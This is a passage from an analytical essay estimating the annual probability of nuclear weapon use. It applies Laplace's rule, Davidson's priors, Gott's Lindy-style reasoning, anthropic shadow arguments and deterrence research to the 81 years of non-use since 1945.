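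Avey's main argument gives a reason to discount many of these wars as trials. He thinks states without nuclear weapons fight nuclear-armed opponents when they can avoid threatening anything vital, and that they hold back so that the opponent would lose more than it gained from a nuclear strike. In the Suez war of 1956, Egypt posed no danger to Britain itself and only 26 members of the British and French forces died, so Britain had almost nothing to gain from using a nuclear weapon. If Avey is right, the 16 wars show that nuclear use is unlikely in wars that the weaker side deliberately kept limited. He warns that nuclear use could follow if a powerful state without the bomb fought a nuclear-armed one for larger aims.

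Pairs of hostile nuclear states are the last candidate. Nine nuclear-armed states make 36 pairs, but Britain and France, for example, are hardly a test. Consider four pairs that are easier to imagine at war, each counted from the year when both had tested a nuclear weapon:

| Pair | Full years | Laplace's rule for next year |
|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union or Russia | 77 | 1.3% |
| United States and China | 62 | 1.6% |
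| India and Pakistan | 28 | 3.3% |
| United States and North Korea | 20 | 4.5% |

If the four risks are independent, the chance that at least one pair sees nuclear use next year is 10%. That is far too high because the rule starts each pair with a 50% risk in its first year, so counting more pairs in effect adds nuclear wars that never happened to the record. Pooling the pairs' records avoids this. There have been 187 pair-years without nuclear use, and four more next year would carry a combined risk of 2.1%. That is still higher than the 1.2% from calendar years because there are now four pairs, while the average since 1945 is a little over two. But pooling assumes that all pairs are equally dangerous, and any count of nuclear pairs leaves out attacks on states without nuclear weapons, such as the 1945 attacks on Japan.

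### Replacing the 50% starting point

Tom Davidson, who works on forecasting AI, objects to Laplace's rule itself and uses nuclear war as one of his examples. People in 1949 had good reasons to think the first year's risk was much lower than the 50% the rule gives. The error shrinks as years pass without a war, but it never quite disappears. Sevilla and Erdil accept that their own version of the rule has the same problem and will be "aggressive" when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

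The record also counts against Laplace's prior. Under that prior, the chance of 81 years without nuclear use was only 1 in 82, the same as the chance of nuclear use in every one of those years. With a constant 1% annual risk, the chance of 81 years without use would be 44%.

Davidson repairs the formula by replacing 1/(*N* + 2) with 1/(*N* + *M* + 2), choosing *M* so that the first-year risk is reasonable. With *M* = 50, the risk is 1/52, or 1.9%, in the first year after August 1949 and 1/129, or about 0.8%, after 77 quiet years. *M* works like extra quiet years added to the start of the record, a property that *Survival Times and Probabilities* also notes for its own prior. Setting it to 50 is like pretending that the nuclear standoff began in 1899. With this repair, counting in months instead of years barely changes the result, since *M* would be about 600 and the annual risk would stay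 at about 0.8%.

The result then depends on *M*, and the record does little to choose between reasonable values.

| *M* | Risk in the first year | Chance of 77 quiet years | Risk next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Laplace) | 50% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 50 | 1.9% | 40% | 0.8% |
| 159 | 0.6% | 68% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 93% | 0.09% |

Davidson suggests basing *M* on how often all-out wars have begun between the two most powerful countries. The value of 159 comes from a related figure in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, whose model produces a war as deadly as the Second World War about once every 161 years. That figure at least comes from outside the nuclear record, but two nuclear powers could fight a war that large without using nuclear weapons, and a state could use one in a much smaller war.

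Using the war data may also count the same evidence twice, because they run to 2003 and so already include 54 of the 77 quiet years. *M* is supposed to reflect what a person could reasonably have believed in 1949, before any of those years had passed. Two world wars had begun in the previous 35 years. Taking that frequency as the first year's risk gives an *M* of about 16 and a risk of 1.1% next year, more than twice the figure from the longer war record.

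The estimate depends on other choices besides *M*. Davidson's full report for Open Philanthropy describes a family of rules with four inputs: the chance of the event on the first trial, the number of imaginary events, the start date and the definition of a trial. The repair above uses one imaginary event, mostly for convenience. If the first year's risk stays at 1.9%, using half an imaginary event gives a risk of 0.5% for next year, and using two gives 1.1%.

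One commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of Davidson's framework, calls the framework useless because a "first trial" has no clear meaning, let alone a sensible probability. The objection is fair for AI research, which had no obvious first attempt. For an exchange of nuclear weapons, the first year can reasonably begin in August 1949. The probability for that year is harder to defend, but the plausible choices here lead to estimates between about 0.4% and 1.1% a year, a narrower range than many arguments about nuclear risk start with. To get below 0.1% a year with Davidson's formula, someone would have to have believed in 1949 that the risk was already about that low, and the 77 years since without an exchange would have lowered their estimate very little.

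## Predicting how long the quiet will last from how long it has lasted

Richard Gott's rule predicts how much longer something will last from its age alone, so it needs neither a list of trials nor a first-year probability. In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) says he thought of it in 1969 while visiting the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations and wondered how much he could predict without it.

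### Gott's argument

Gott published the argument in *Nature* in 1993. Applied to the absence of nuclear use, it has three premises:

1. The quiet run will end some day.
2. We are observing it at an ordinary moment, equally likely to fall anywhere between its start and its end.
3. We know its age and nothing else that bears on its length.

Gott calls the idea that our moment is ordinary the Copernican principle, after the astronomer who argued that the Earth is not at the center of the universe. If it is right, there is a 50% chance that we are in the middle half of the period without nuclear use. At the start of that middle half, a quarter of the period has passed, so the time remaining is three times the time elapsed. At the end, three quarters have passed, so the time remaining is a third of the time elapsed. The quiet has lasted 81 years, so there is a 50% chance that it will last between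 27 and 243 more, ending between about 2053 and 2269.

For a 95% interval, Gott leaves out 2.5% at each end. The interval for the remaining quiet then runs from 1/39 to 39 times its past length, or about 2 to 3,160 more years.

The same reasoning applies to any number of further years. The quiet lasts at least *t* more years only if the 81 years so far make up no more than 81/(81 + *t*) of the whole run. If we are at a random point in that run, the chance that it lasts that long is also 81/(81 + *t*). The chance of nuclear use is therefore 11% in the next ten years and 50% in the next 81.

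### Why agreement with Laplace is no confirmation

The time-invariant version of Laplace's rule also gave 11% for the next decade, so the two methods may seem to confirm each other. They don't, because they make the same assumption. Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, set out the Bayesian form of Gott's argument, which starts from a prior for the total length of the run, *L*. This prior is proportional to 1/*L*, so a length between 10 and 100 years is as probable as one between 100 and 1,000. If we arrive at a random moment, the chance of finding the run at age 81 is also proportional to 1/*L*, for any *L* above 81. Multiplying the two gives 1/*L*². After rescaling, the chance of at least *t* more quiet years is

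∫ 81/*L*² d*L*, from 81 + *t* to infinity, = 81/(81 + *t*).

The time-invariant rule in effect treats every possible rate of nuclear use, λ, as equally likely. For a given rate, the chance of 81 quiet years is e^(−81λ), and adding this up over all rates gives 1/81. The same sum for 81 + *t* years gives 1/(81 + *t*). Dividing the second sum by the first gives the chance of *t* more quiet years, which is again 81/(81 + *t*). Both calculations assume that we have no idea whether nuclear weapons usually go unused for years, centuries or millennia, so anyone who rejects that assumption should reject both results.

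### Caves's objection

The physicist Carlton Caves thought Gott's rule had to be wrong when he read about it in the *New Yorker* in 1999. His paper *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000) tests the rule on cases where the answer is already known. For a woman who has just turned 50, the rule gives a 50% chance of living past 100 and a one-third chance of living past 150. For a prisoner who is 20 minutes into a 30-minute countdown to the release of poison gas, it gives a two-thirds chance of at least ten more minutes, when exactly ten remain. An atom with an average life of 20 minutes has a 5% chance of lasting another hour, whatever its age, but Gott's rule gives 20% if the atom is 15 minutes old.

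Caves traces these errors to the moment when the observer learns the age. In a large collection of things in progress, of all ages, half are in the first half of their lives, however long they last, so Gott's rule is correct for someone who picks one at random without knowing its age. But the observer needs the age to make a prediction. Once the age is known, only things of that age are relevant, and how many of them will reach twice that age depends on how long such things usually last. Learning that the nuclear quiet is 81 years old rules out every total length below 81 years but leaves the relative probabilities of the longer ones unchanged.

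Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that this objection also applies to the Bayesian version. Long-lasting things are more likely than short-lived ones to be in progress when somebody looks, which adds a factor of *L* that cancels the 1/*L* from the random moment. Getting Gott's predictions therefore requires a prior of 1/*L*² for all such things, past, present and future. (Treating every rate as equally likely implies exactly this prior, so Caves's correction leads back to the time-invariant rule.) Caves thinks the prior is reasonable only for something with no identifiable time scale.

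Caves also listed 24 dogs belonging to people in his department. For each of the six that were over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that it would not live to twice its age. Caves gave him two-to-one odds, so by his own rule Gott could expect to gain $3,000. "I don't do bets," Gott said in Physics World's *Life, longevity, and a $6000 bet* (2000), adding that his formula works for a dog picked at random from the whole list. By 2008 all six dogs had died, and none had doubled its age. Gott was right about the whole list, but in his reply he conceded Caves's main point, which also applies to the nuclear quiet because, like each of the old dogs, it is a single case whose age we know.

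Monton and Kierland think Caves is attacking a claim Gott never made. Gott says that actuarial data predict a person's lifetime better than his formula does, and that nobody should use the formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there specifically to see it begin. Monton and Kierland add that the 1/*L* prior can be read as describing only things now in progress, in which case it already allows for long-lasting things being easier to come across. They imagine a visitor who knows nothing about geysers and finds one that has been spouting for ten minutes and another that has been spouting for years. They think the visitor should expect the older one to go on for longer. That seems right, but the expectation comes from the visitor's prior about geysers and can't be justified by the Copernican principle, so Caves is right on this point.

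Gott's successes don't settle the matter either. In 1969 he gave the Berlin Wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down after 20. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, reports that of the 44 New York plays running when Gott's paper appeared, 42 had closed by 2016, all within his 95% intervals. But those intervals are very wide, and some success is guaranteed. If someone had predicted at regular intervals since 1945 that the nuclear quiet would last as long again as it already had, every forecast made before early 1986 would already have proved too short. If a country used a nuclear weapon tomorrow, every later forecast would prove too long, so half would have erred in each direction, whatever the risk had been. Ord shows that the same balance holds for human lives, even though it is useless to predict that a child of five will die at ten and a woman of 60 at 120.

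### The Lindy effect

Gott's rule is one version of the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it is likely to continue. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot named the effect in 1982 after an anecdote, set among the regulars at Lindy's delicatessen, about predicting comedians' careers.

If the annual risk is constant and known, there is no Lindy effect, because the length of the quiet so far doesn't change the expected wait. In an interview quoted in Slashdot's *Nobel Prize-Winning Physicist Predicts Humankind Won't Survive Another 50 Years*, the physicist David Gross puts the risk of nuclear war at 2% a year and the expected wait at about 35 years. At that risk, the chance of war reaches 50% after about 35 years, but the average wait is 50 years. Someone certain of the 2% in 1945 would have predicted the same wait then as now, despite the 81 quiet years since.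 Gott's rule gives an even chance of use within the next 81 years because it bases its estimate on how long the quiet has already lasted.

The exact forms of the Lindy effect follow a power law. For something that has lasted 81 years, the chance that its total life exceeds *L* years is (81/*L*)^α, where a larger α means an earlier end. According to Ord, α must be 2 if the *average* remaining life always equals the present age, and 1 if the *median* does, which means an even chance of lasting as long again. He also describes a mechanism proposed by the essayist Nassim Taleb that gives an α of 1/2, in which a thing's robustness drifts at random and the thing ends when its robustness falls too low.

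| Version of the Lindy effect | α | Nuclear use within 10 years | Even chance of use within | Chance of 81 more quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average remaining life equals age | 2 | 21% | 34 years | 25% |
| Median remaining life equals age (Gott) | 1 | 11% | 81 years | 50% |
| Random drift | 1/2 | 6% | 243 years | 71% |

"It has lasted 81 years, so expect another 81" could mean that the average remaining time is 81 years or that the median is. The risk over the next decade is nearly twice as high if 81 years is the average. In Gott's version the average is infinite, because extremely long runs, though unlikely, raise it without limit.

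### Learning that the risk is low, or lowering it

An estimate of nuclear risk can fall over a quiet period because we learn that the risk was low all along, or because the risk itself falls. Ord illustrates the first with a radioactive material whose half-life is unknown. Each hour without a decay makes a short half-life less plausible, so the observer expects a longer wait, though nothing about the material has changed. If we initially treat every constant risk up to some maximum as equally likely, the estimated annual risk after *t* quiet years approaches 1/*t*.

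A real fall in risk needs a cause. In *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution*, dAmbruoso (2021) suggests one, arguing that nuclear crises force governments to learn to accommodate each other, which has led to hotlines and détentes.

The two explanations can produce the same forecast. If we knew that the true risk had fallen as 1/*t*, from about 10% a year in 1955 to 6% in 1962 and 1.2% now, the chance of use in the next decade would be 11%, the same as with a constant but unknown risk. But with a fall that steep, the chance of getting from 1946 to today without nuclear use would have been only 1 in 81. A gentler fall, say from 2% a year to 0.5%, fits the record much better.

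If our estimate has fallen only because we have learned that the risk was always low, then governments did nothing to lower it, and cutting the hotlines would not raise it. But if hotlines and habits of restraint lowered the risk, losing them could raise it, and the 81 years without nuclear use would be a poor guide to what followed. Ord points out that an observer could tell the two cases apart by inspecting the object closely or by running the experiment many times. Nobody can rerun the nuclear age, so we have to look at why governments have held back.

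The estimate can fall even while the true risk is rising, so a falling estimate is not evidence that the world is getting safer. Suppose the risk has grown in proportion to the time since 1945, but we don't know how steeply. The estimate for next year would then be 2.4%, twice Gott's figure. Each further quiet year would still lower it, because the evidence for a shallower slope would more than offset another year of growth.

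### Testing the argument on the nuclear quiet

Gott's argument assumes that the quiet will end. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that he is not justified in assuming that the human race will end. The same objection applies to nuclear non-use, because governments could dismantle every nuclear weapon and never build another. The more likely this is, the more Gott's rule overstates the danger.

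Rendall (2022), by contrast, thinks that deterrence cannot last indefinitely and that nuclear war is inevitable in the long term. One way to quantify this view is to set a floor below which the annual risk can never fall. Ord shows that the Lindy effect then fades with time, because it depends on the possibility of risks arbitrarily close to zero. A floor of 0.1% a year would raise the chance of use in the next decade only from 11% to 12%. But it would cut the top of Gott's 95% interval from 3,160 years to about 1,050, so the very long periods of non-use in that interval shouldn't be taken seriously.

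It is also doubtful that we are observing the quiet at an ordinary moment. People ask about nuclear use most when it seems close, as they did during the American war with Iran in 2026. Monton and Kierland argue that a special moment is harmless if it carries no information about timing. In their example, a park ranger takes visitors to see a geyser at the moment it turns purple, which happens once per eruption, but nobody knows whether it happens early or late. A war involving a nuclear-armed state does carry information about timing, because nuclear use is more likely during one than in a calm year. If most people ask during such wars, they are asking nearer the end of the quiet than Gott's rule assumes. The sensible response is to estimate the risk from the war itself, which the rule ignores. For a catastrophe that left nobody to ask, survival selection would also distort the choice of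 moment.

Caves's condition, that the phenomenon has no identifiable time scale, is harder to judge. A baseball example shows how much outside knowledge can matter. In 1996, when the Chicago White Sox had not won the World Series since 1917, a journalist asked Gott how much longer they would have to wait. Glanz (2000) recalls in *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* that Gott gave a 95% chance of a win after the next two years but before 5077. They won in 2005. Caves calculates that Gott's rule gave a 10% chance of a win by then, while assuming that all 30 clubs have an equal chance each year gives 26%.

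We have no other nuclear ages to compare ours with, but human institutions have time scales. Caves suggests a generation of about 30 years or a human lifetime, because the people who run institutions and are loyal to them change over such periods. He proposes an annual risk of (1/*T*)(*T*/τ)^β for something of age *T*, where τ is the time scale. If β is 0, this is Gott's rule, and if β is 1, the risk is constant at 1/τ. Caves tries a τ of 60 years and a β of 1/2 on the journal *Nature*. With the same values, the chance of nuclear use in the next decade is 13%, close to Gott's 11%, but the chance of 500 more years without use drops from 14% to 2%. The 60 years are only illustrative, but Gott's forecast for the next decade changes much less than his forecast for the next few centuries.

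The memory of 1945 is the obvious candidate for a time scale. A child who was ten when the bombs fell on Japan would be 91 now. If leaders have held back partly because they or their voters remember Hiroshima, the risk should rise as those people die. Memory can also distort judgments of the risk. Gulf News' *Why a nuclear war is still very possible* cites a 1951 letter in which Harvard's president, James Conant, told his twenty-first-century successor that many people expected a third world war within the decade. The article suggests that two recent world wars had made them too pessimistic, and that a long calm may now be making people too confident.

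If fading memory raises the risk of nuclear use, its effect on the estimate depends on how fast the risk grows. The Lindy effect still holds if the risk grows as any fixed power of time, but not if it grows exponentially, as the human death rate does in later life. Suppose the risk had doubled every 20 years since 1945, from an unknown starting level. The estimate for next year would be about 3.6%, and it would never fall below 3.4%, however long the quiet lasted. There is no direct evidence that the risk has grown like this. Schools and films can keep the memory of Hiroshima alive after the last survivors die, and a norm against nuclear use might grow stronger with age.

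## Whether survivors can trust a record of survival

Neither Laplace's rule nor Gott's rule accounts for survival selection, the worry that a bad enough war would have left nobody to record it. *Anthropic Arguments and MAD* (2013) describes how people apply this worry to the Cold War. They argue that if a near miss had gone slightly differently, nobody would be here to look back. Since success was the only outcome anyone could have observed, they conclude that it is weak evidence of how well deterrence worked.

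### The anthropic shadow

The argument comes from research on cosmic disasters. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered events that could destroy the Earth, including a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light. They think the survival of life on Earth for nearly four billion years gives "a false sense of security", because observers can exist only in places that have escaped so far. Even if such events sterilized a typical region every 10,000 years, the few remaining observers would find no such event in their own past.

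They therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on our survival. If such disasters were frequent, almost all civilizations would have arisen on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang. From this late date they conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that the disasters happen less than about once per billion years. They add that this limit does not cover nuclear annihilation, which became possible only with a particular technology.

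Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the problem its name. The shadow covers the disasters that observers could not find in their own past. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in some period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. The chance that survivors find an eruption in their past is then

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1/11.

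The true probability is 5.5 times that. This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero, so they conclude that "we should have no confidence" in historical estimates for events certain to kill everyone. They list nuclear war among such threats, although the paper is mostly about natural hazards.

### How much depends on the number of survivors

Few nuclear wars would leave nobody at all. Let *s* be the number of observers after a nuclear war as a share of the number in a quiet history. Imagine many worlds, each with its own nuclear age and the same annual risk, and let *q* be the chance of 81 quiet years at that risk. If we pick a person at random from everyone alive now in all those worlds, the chance that this person finds a quiet record is

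*q* / (*q* + *s*(1 − *q*)).

*q* is 92% for an annual risk of 0.1% and 1.6% for an annual risk of 5%. The table shows how strongly a record of non-use favors the lower risk for different values of *s*.

| *s* | Finds a quiet record if risk is 0.1% | Finds a quiet record if risk is 5% | Odds in favor of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 1.6% | 59 to 1 |
| 0.9 | 93% | 1.7% | 53 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 96% | 3.1% | 31 to 1 |
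| 0.1 | 99% | 14% | 7 to 1 |
| 0.05 | 99.6% | 24% | 4 to 1 |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | even |

If *s* is 0, everyone able to check the record finds non-use, so the 81 years provide no evidence. But the evidence weakens fairly slowly as *s* falls. If a war would kill half of humanity, the odds would still be 31 to 1.

*Nuclear Fine-Tuning and the Illusion of Teleology* (Reed, 2022) assumes that a global nuclear war would cut the population by 95%, which corresponds to the row for 0.05. Reed takes many worlds as a premise and supposes, for the sake of argument, that the chance of such a war before 2020 was also 95%. About half of all people would then live in worlds that had escaped it, so Reed thinks our escape is no reason to believe the risk was low. But it is still some reason, because even with so few survivors, a quiet record is four times as likely at an annual risk of 0.1% as at 5%.

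Survival selection barely distorts the record of wartime use in general. The bombings of 1945 killed at most about 210,000 people, which puts *s* above 0.999. A war that killed 10 million people today, the threshold for a nuclear catastrophe, would put it at about 0.999. Survival selection could substantially distort the count of wartime uses only if use often led to a war that left few survivors. Suppose nine uses in ten stayed limited and the tenth killed everyone. Then *s* would average 0.9 after a first use, which gives a ratio of 53 to 1. Allowing for further uses at the same annual risk would lower the ratio to about 39 to 1.

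A much larger war would probably leave many survivors too. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster thought that nuclear weapons were 500 times as likely to kill over a tenth of humanity by 2030 as to leave fewer than 5,000 people alive. Survivors also have children, and a war in 1962 would have left more than 60 years for the population to recover. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* credits Michael Vassar with the related objection that if nuclear wars were likely and people usually rebuilt afterwards, we should expect to find traces of one in our past. At a risk of 5% a year and an *s* of 0.1, 86% of the people alive now would be living after a nuclear war.

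The value of *s* also depends on who counts as an observer. A commenter on *nuclear war anthropics* guesses that a war with a billion deaths would leave a tenth as many people interested in this kind of reasoning, because it would destroy universities and keep the survivors busy. That would put *s* at about 0.1 even though most people would have survived. But survivors with no interest in probability would still know that a nuclear war had happened, so it is hard to see why they shouldn't count.

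Whether the shadow argument is right still matters for wars that kill everyone without a limited stage first, such as a full launch on a false alarm.

### Whether survival is itself evidence

*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) argues that survival is evidence about the risk even for disasters that would leave nobody alive. Thomas divides the evidence into two parts, the fact that we are here and the record we find when we look. If any nuclear use would have killed everyone, someone alive in 2026 learns nothing more by checking whether nuclear weapons have been used. But this person was 59 times as likely to be here at a risk of 0.1% a year as at 5%, so being alive provides the evidence for a lower risk that had seemed to be lost.

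If some disasters are survivable, the two parts have opposite effects on the estimated rate. Survivors' records contain too few eruptions, which suggests that the true rate is higher than the recorded one, but survival itself suggests that eruptions are rare. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, because once we know how many eruptions there were, the chance of surviving them all depends on how deadly they are, not on how often they happen. He thinks Ćirković and colleagues gave too much attention to the first effect, and he makes the same criticism of Tegmark and Bostrom. Their method puts the average interval between cosmic disasters above 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, while counting survival as ordinary evidence puts it above 4.5 billion.

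To test whether it matters that we could not have observed our own extinction, Thomas imagines Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars and would survive whatever happened to the Earth. Jill can clearly treat the Earth's survival as evidence about the risk from volcanoes, just as she could learn from a run of coin tosses. Jack knows the same facts about the Earth. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason why that should tell either of them anything about volcanoes.

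Another commenter on *nuclear war anthropics* defends the opposite view. A family that has lived in Washington for three generations would probably have died in a nuclear war, so the commenter thinks the absence of war is weaker evidence for them than for someone in New Zealand. If so, two people who had read the same history books should disagree about nuclear risk because of where their grandparents lived. Thomas's answer, that they should agree, is more plausible.

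### The firing squad

The philosopher John Leslie made a similar point with a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 expert marksmen, all of whom miss. Leslie thought the prisoner should suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he wouldn't be alive to wonder about it if they had not missed. The philosopher Elliott Sober replied that survival is the only result the prisoner could have observed, so observing it favors neither intent nor chance, although a bystander could conclude that the marksmen missed on purpose. This would imply that the bystander could be sure of a plot and the prisoner could not, even after they had shared their evidence.

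Another reply accepts Leslie's conclusion but limits it to people who were alive before the shooting. A woman born in 1940 resembles the prisoner, because she was alive before the first atomic bomb. Her granddaughter might never have been born if there had been an all-out war. But the grandmother can tell her granddaughter everything she knows about the Cold War, and it would be strange if only the grandmother could conclude from this that the risk was low.

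*Against Anthropic Shadow* uses Russian roulette to test whether survival carries information. A player picks one of two guns at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. After surviving the first round, the player must play again and can keep the same gun or switch. Someone who thinks survival carries no information has no reason to keep the gun. Yet a player who plans to keep it has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, while one who plans to switch has about one chance in 1,000, because switching guarantees a turn with the dangerous gun. Jonas Moss, who had defended the view that survival tells the player nothing, conceded in the comments that the example counted against it, but remained "uncomfortable pretending we could have observed non-existence".

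### What each side has to assume

Thomas's argument also depends on a premise, that people should match their confidence to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. *Doomsday and Objective Chance* (Thomas 2021) develops a version of this principle, which Thomas expects to be controversial. In the main alternatives, you start by imagining that you don't yet know who you are. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from some group of observers, called the reference class. The self-indication assumption also makes a universe more probable the more observers it contains, which has the awkward result of favoring crowded universes before anyone has considered any astronomical evidence.

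If there is only one world, the two assumptions agree. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* compares a Cold War that had a 99% chance of ending in extinction with one that had a 10% chance. Given survival, both assumptions favor the safer Cold War by 90 to 1, the ratio of the two chances of survival. They could disagree only if the histories still possible had different populations, and in this example every history in which people survive has the same population.

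The shadow appears if there are many worlds with the same unknown risk and the reference class contains only people living at the same point in history. The table for *s* is based on both assumptions. Adding self-indication removes the shadow. With an *s* of 0.1, worlds with a risk of 0.1% have about eight times as many people now as worlds with a risk of 5%. Multiplying that by the 7 to 1 ratio from the record restores the full ratio of 59 to 1.

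Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a different approach for the search for life on other planets. They multiply the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance of selecting you from all observers. The result is usually the share of observers in your situation. A woman born in Wales who knew nothing about country sizes should therefore raise her estimate of the Welsh share of the population. Widening the reference class only multiplies this share by a second share, so they conclude that any class large enough for the question leads to the same substantive conclusions.

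One of their results seems to support the anthropic shadow, but it assumes that a world that fails never has observers, and every world with a nuclear war had people in it beforehand. The result is that if life could arise on many planets, our existence shows little more than that observers were likely to arise on at least one of them. Applied to nuclear wars that leave no survivors, the same formula gives odds of 59 to 1 in favor of the lower risk if there is one world, but about even odds if there are 1,000.

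Including those people changes the odds considerably. The annual risk affects both the share of people alive now who have a quiet record and the share of all people who are alive now, so a class limited to the present looks too small by the standard of Brewer and colleagues. Suppose that in each world earlier generations outnumber the people of a quiet present by ten to one. The odds in favor of 0.1% are then about 54 to 1, even if a war leaves no survivors. Adding future people would lower the odds again, because safer worlds have more of them, which would make it more surprising to find oneself so early. That is the Doomsday argument, which is about the size of the future population and would apply even if the record of the past were perfect.

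The table compares these assumptions for an *s* of 0.1.

| Assumptions | Odds in favor of 0.1% over 5% |
|---|---|
| One world, self-sampling or self-indication | 59 to 1 |
| Many worlds with the same risk, self-sampling from people alive now | 7 to 1 |
| The same, with earlier generations included | 54 to 1 |
| Many worlds with the same risk, self-indication | 59 to 1 |
| Many worlds, half at each risk | 59 to 1 |

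Only the second row shows a strong shadow. *Against Anthropic Shadow* points out that Bostrom, who co-wrote both original papers, has argued that conclusions like this deserve trust only if they don't depend much on the reference class.

The last row is a problem for anyone who uses many worlds to explain our good luck. Different worlds would probably have different risks, because their leaders, weapons and alliances would differ. If half the worlds had a risk of 0.1% a year and the other half 5%, about 98% of the people who had seen eighty years of non-use would live in the safer half, no matter how many people survived the wars in other worlds.

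## Deterrence as the explanation of non-use

The usual explanation for the 81 years of non-use is deterrence: leaders who could have used nuclear weapons refrained because they expected the harm from retaliation to outweigh anything they could gain. Fear of retaliation can keep nuclear-armed states from going to war with each other, and it can stop them from using nuclear weapons once a war has begun. Most of the statistical evidence is about the first effect, because nuclear-armed states have rarely fought each other.

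### The theory and its conditions

Suppose a leader would gain *G* by using a nuclear weapon, the chance of retaliation is *r*, and retaliation would do harm *C*. Use makes sense only if *G* is greater than *rC*. Because *C* can include the loss of a country's largest cities, even a small chance of retaliation may be enough to deter use. If *C* is a thousand times *G*, any *r* above 0.1% should deter the leader.

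Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist best known for defending deterrence theory, thought that a small arsenal was enough to deter an attack. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), he argued that an attacker could never be sure of destroying every warhead, and that even reckless leaders would understand what a single surviving warhead could do. He therefore expected a slow spread of nuclear weapons to make war less likely. His conditions were that part of the arsenal must appear able to survive an attack, that its survival must not depend on firing early at what may be a false alarm, and that the weapons must be secure against accidental or unauthorized use.

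The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why it matters so much that nuclear weapons can survive an attack. A leader who thinks the enemy may be about to attack has to choose between striking first and risking being struck. Suppose an enemy attack would do 100 units of damage, and striking first would cut this to 30 by destroying most of the enemy's missiles. Striking first is then the better choice once the chance of an attack exceeds 30%. The enemy can make the same calculation, which makes an attack more likely. But if the enemy keeps its missiles in submarines, and striking first would cut the damage only to 95, the threshold rises to 95% and neither side has much reason to strike first.

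Threats also have to be credible. During the Cold War it was hard to believe that an American president would destroy Moscow over Berlin, knowing that New York would be next. Schelling's answer was "the threat that leaves something to chance". A government can put its forces on alert or send troops into a disputed city, and each step raises the risk of a war that neither side wants. The opponent then fears losing control of events, even if it doubts that anyone would start a nuclear war on purpose. If Schelling is right, deterrence can't reduce the risk of nuclear use to zero, because a crisis with no chance of getting out of hand wouldn't deter anyone. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* models this idea formally and finds that the nuclear era should be more peaceful, but that the conflicts that do occur may be more aggressive and decisive.

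Finally, deterrence requires leaders to weigh consequences and to care more about their country's survival than about pride or revenge. A dictator who expects to lose power and probably his life in a conventional defeat has much less to fear from retaliation.

The historian John Lewis Gaddis made a more modest claim in a 1986 article that gave the "long peace" its name. He treated nuclear deterrence as one of several reasons the superpowers had not fought. He also credited the contest's having only two powers, which made it simpler to manage than one among five or six, and spy satellites, which had made it harder to prepare a surprise attack.

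### Do nuclear weapons prevent wars?

Bell and Miller (2013) found in a reanalysis that pairs of nuclear-armed states were not significantly less likely to fight wars than pairs without nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus's *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (2009) had claimed that war is millions of times less likely when both states have nuclear weapons, a result Bell and Miller attribute to a computational error.

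There are too few cases to tell whether nuclear weapons affect how often countries go to war. India and Pakistan, probably the best before-and-after comparison, fought three wars in the 51 years between independence in 1947 and the nuclear tests of 1998. In the 28 years since, they have fought one, at Kargil in 1999, if a war means at least 1,000 battle deaths. If the rate hadn't changed, we would expect 1.6 wars in that time, with a 51% chance of one or none. Even if Kargil doesn't count, the chance of no wars is 19%.

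Bell and Miller also point out that nuclear-armed states have other reasons not to fight each other. Conventional war between great powers is very destructive, and most of these states are far apart. A comparison that does not account for these reasons will credit nuclear weapons with peace that would have existed anyway.

Researchers also disagree about pairs of states where only one side has nuclear weapons. Rauchhaus found more disputes and more wars in such pairs. Bell and Miller, in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, found more low-level conflict but no more war. They think this is because nuclear-armed states take on wider interests and so quarrel with new opponents. Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, objects that this result depends on including every possible pair of states and on pooling very different pairs in one regression. With other methods,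 the emboldening effect looks weaker, and nuclear-armed states are less likely to be the target of a military dispute.

Studying only crises excludes pairs of states with nothing to fight about. *Nuclear Weapons as Shields* (Beardsley and Asal, 2009) did this for all international crises from 1945 to 2000. Opponents of nuclear-armed states were more restrained in turning to violence, which suggests that deterrence lowers the risk in each crisis. But nuclear weapons had little effect on how often crises occurred.

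Deterrence might even increase the number of small conflicts. According to the "stability–instability paradox", states feel freer to start them when they are confident the fighting won't turn nuclear. The evidence is mixed. Rauchhaus supports the paradox, while Bell and Miller found little sign of it after allowing for how much each pair of states had fought before getting nuclear weapons. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021) found only limited support in three pairs: India and Pakistan, China and India, and North Korea and the United States. They used synthetic control, which compares each pair with a weighted average of other pairs that had a similar history up to the point when the pair became nuclear-armed.

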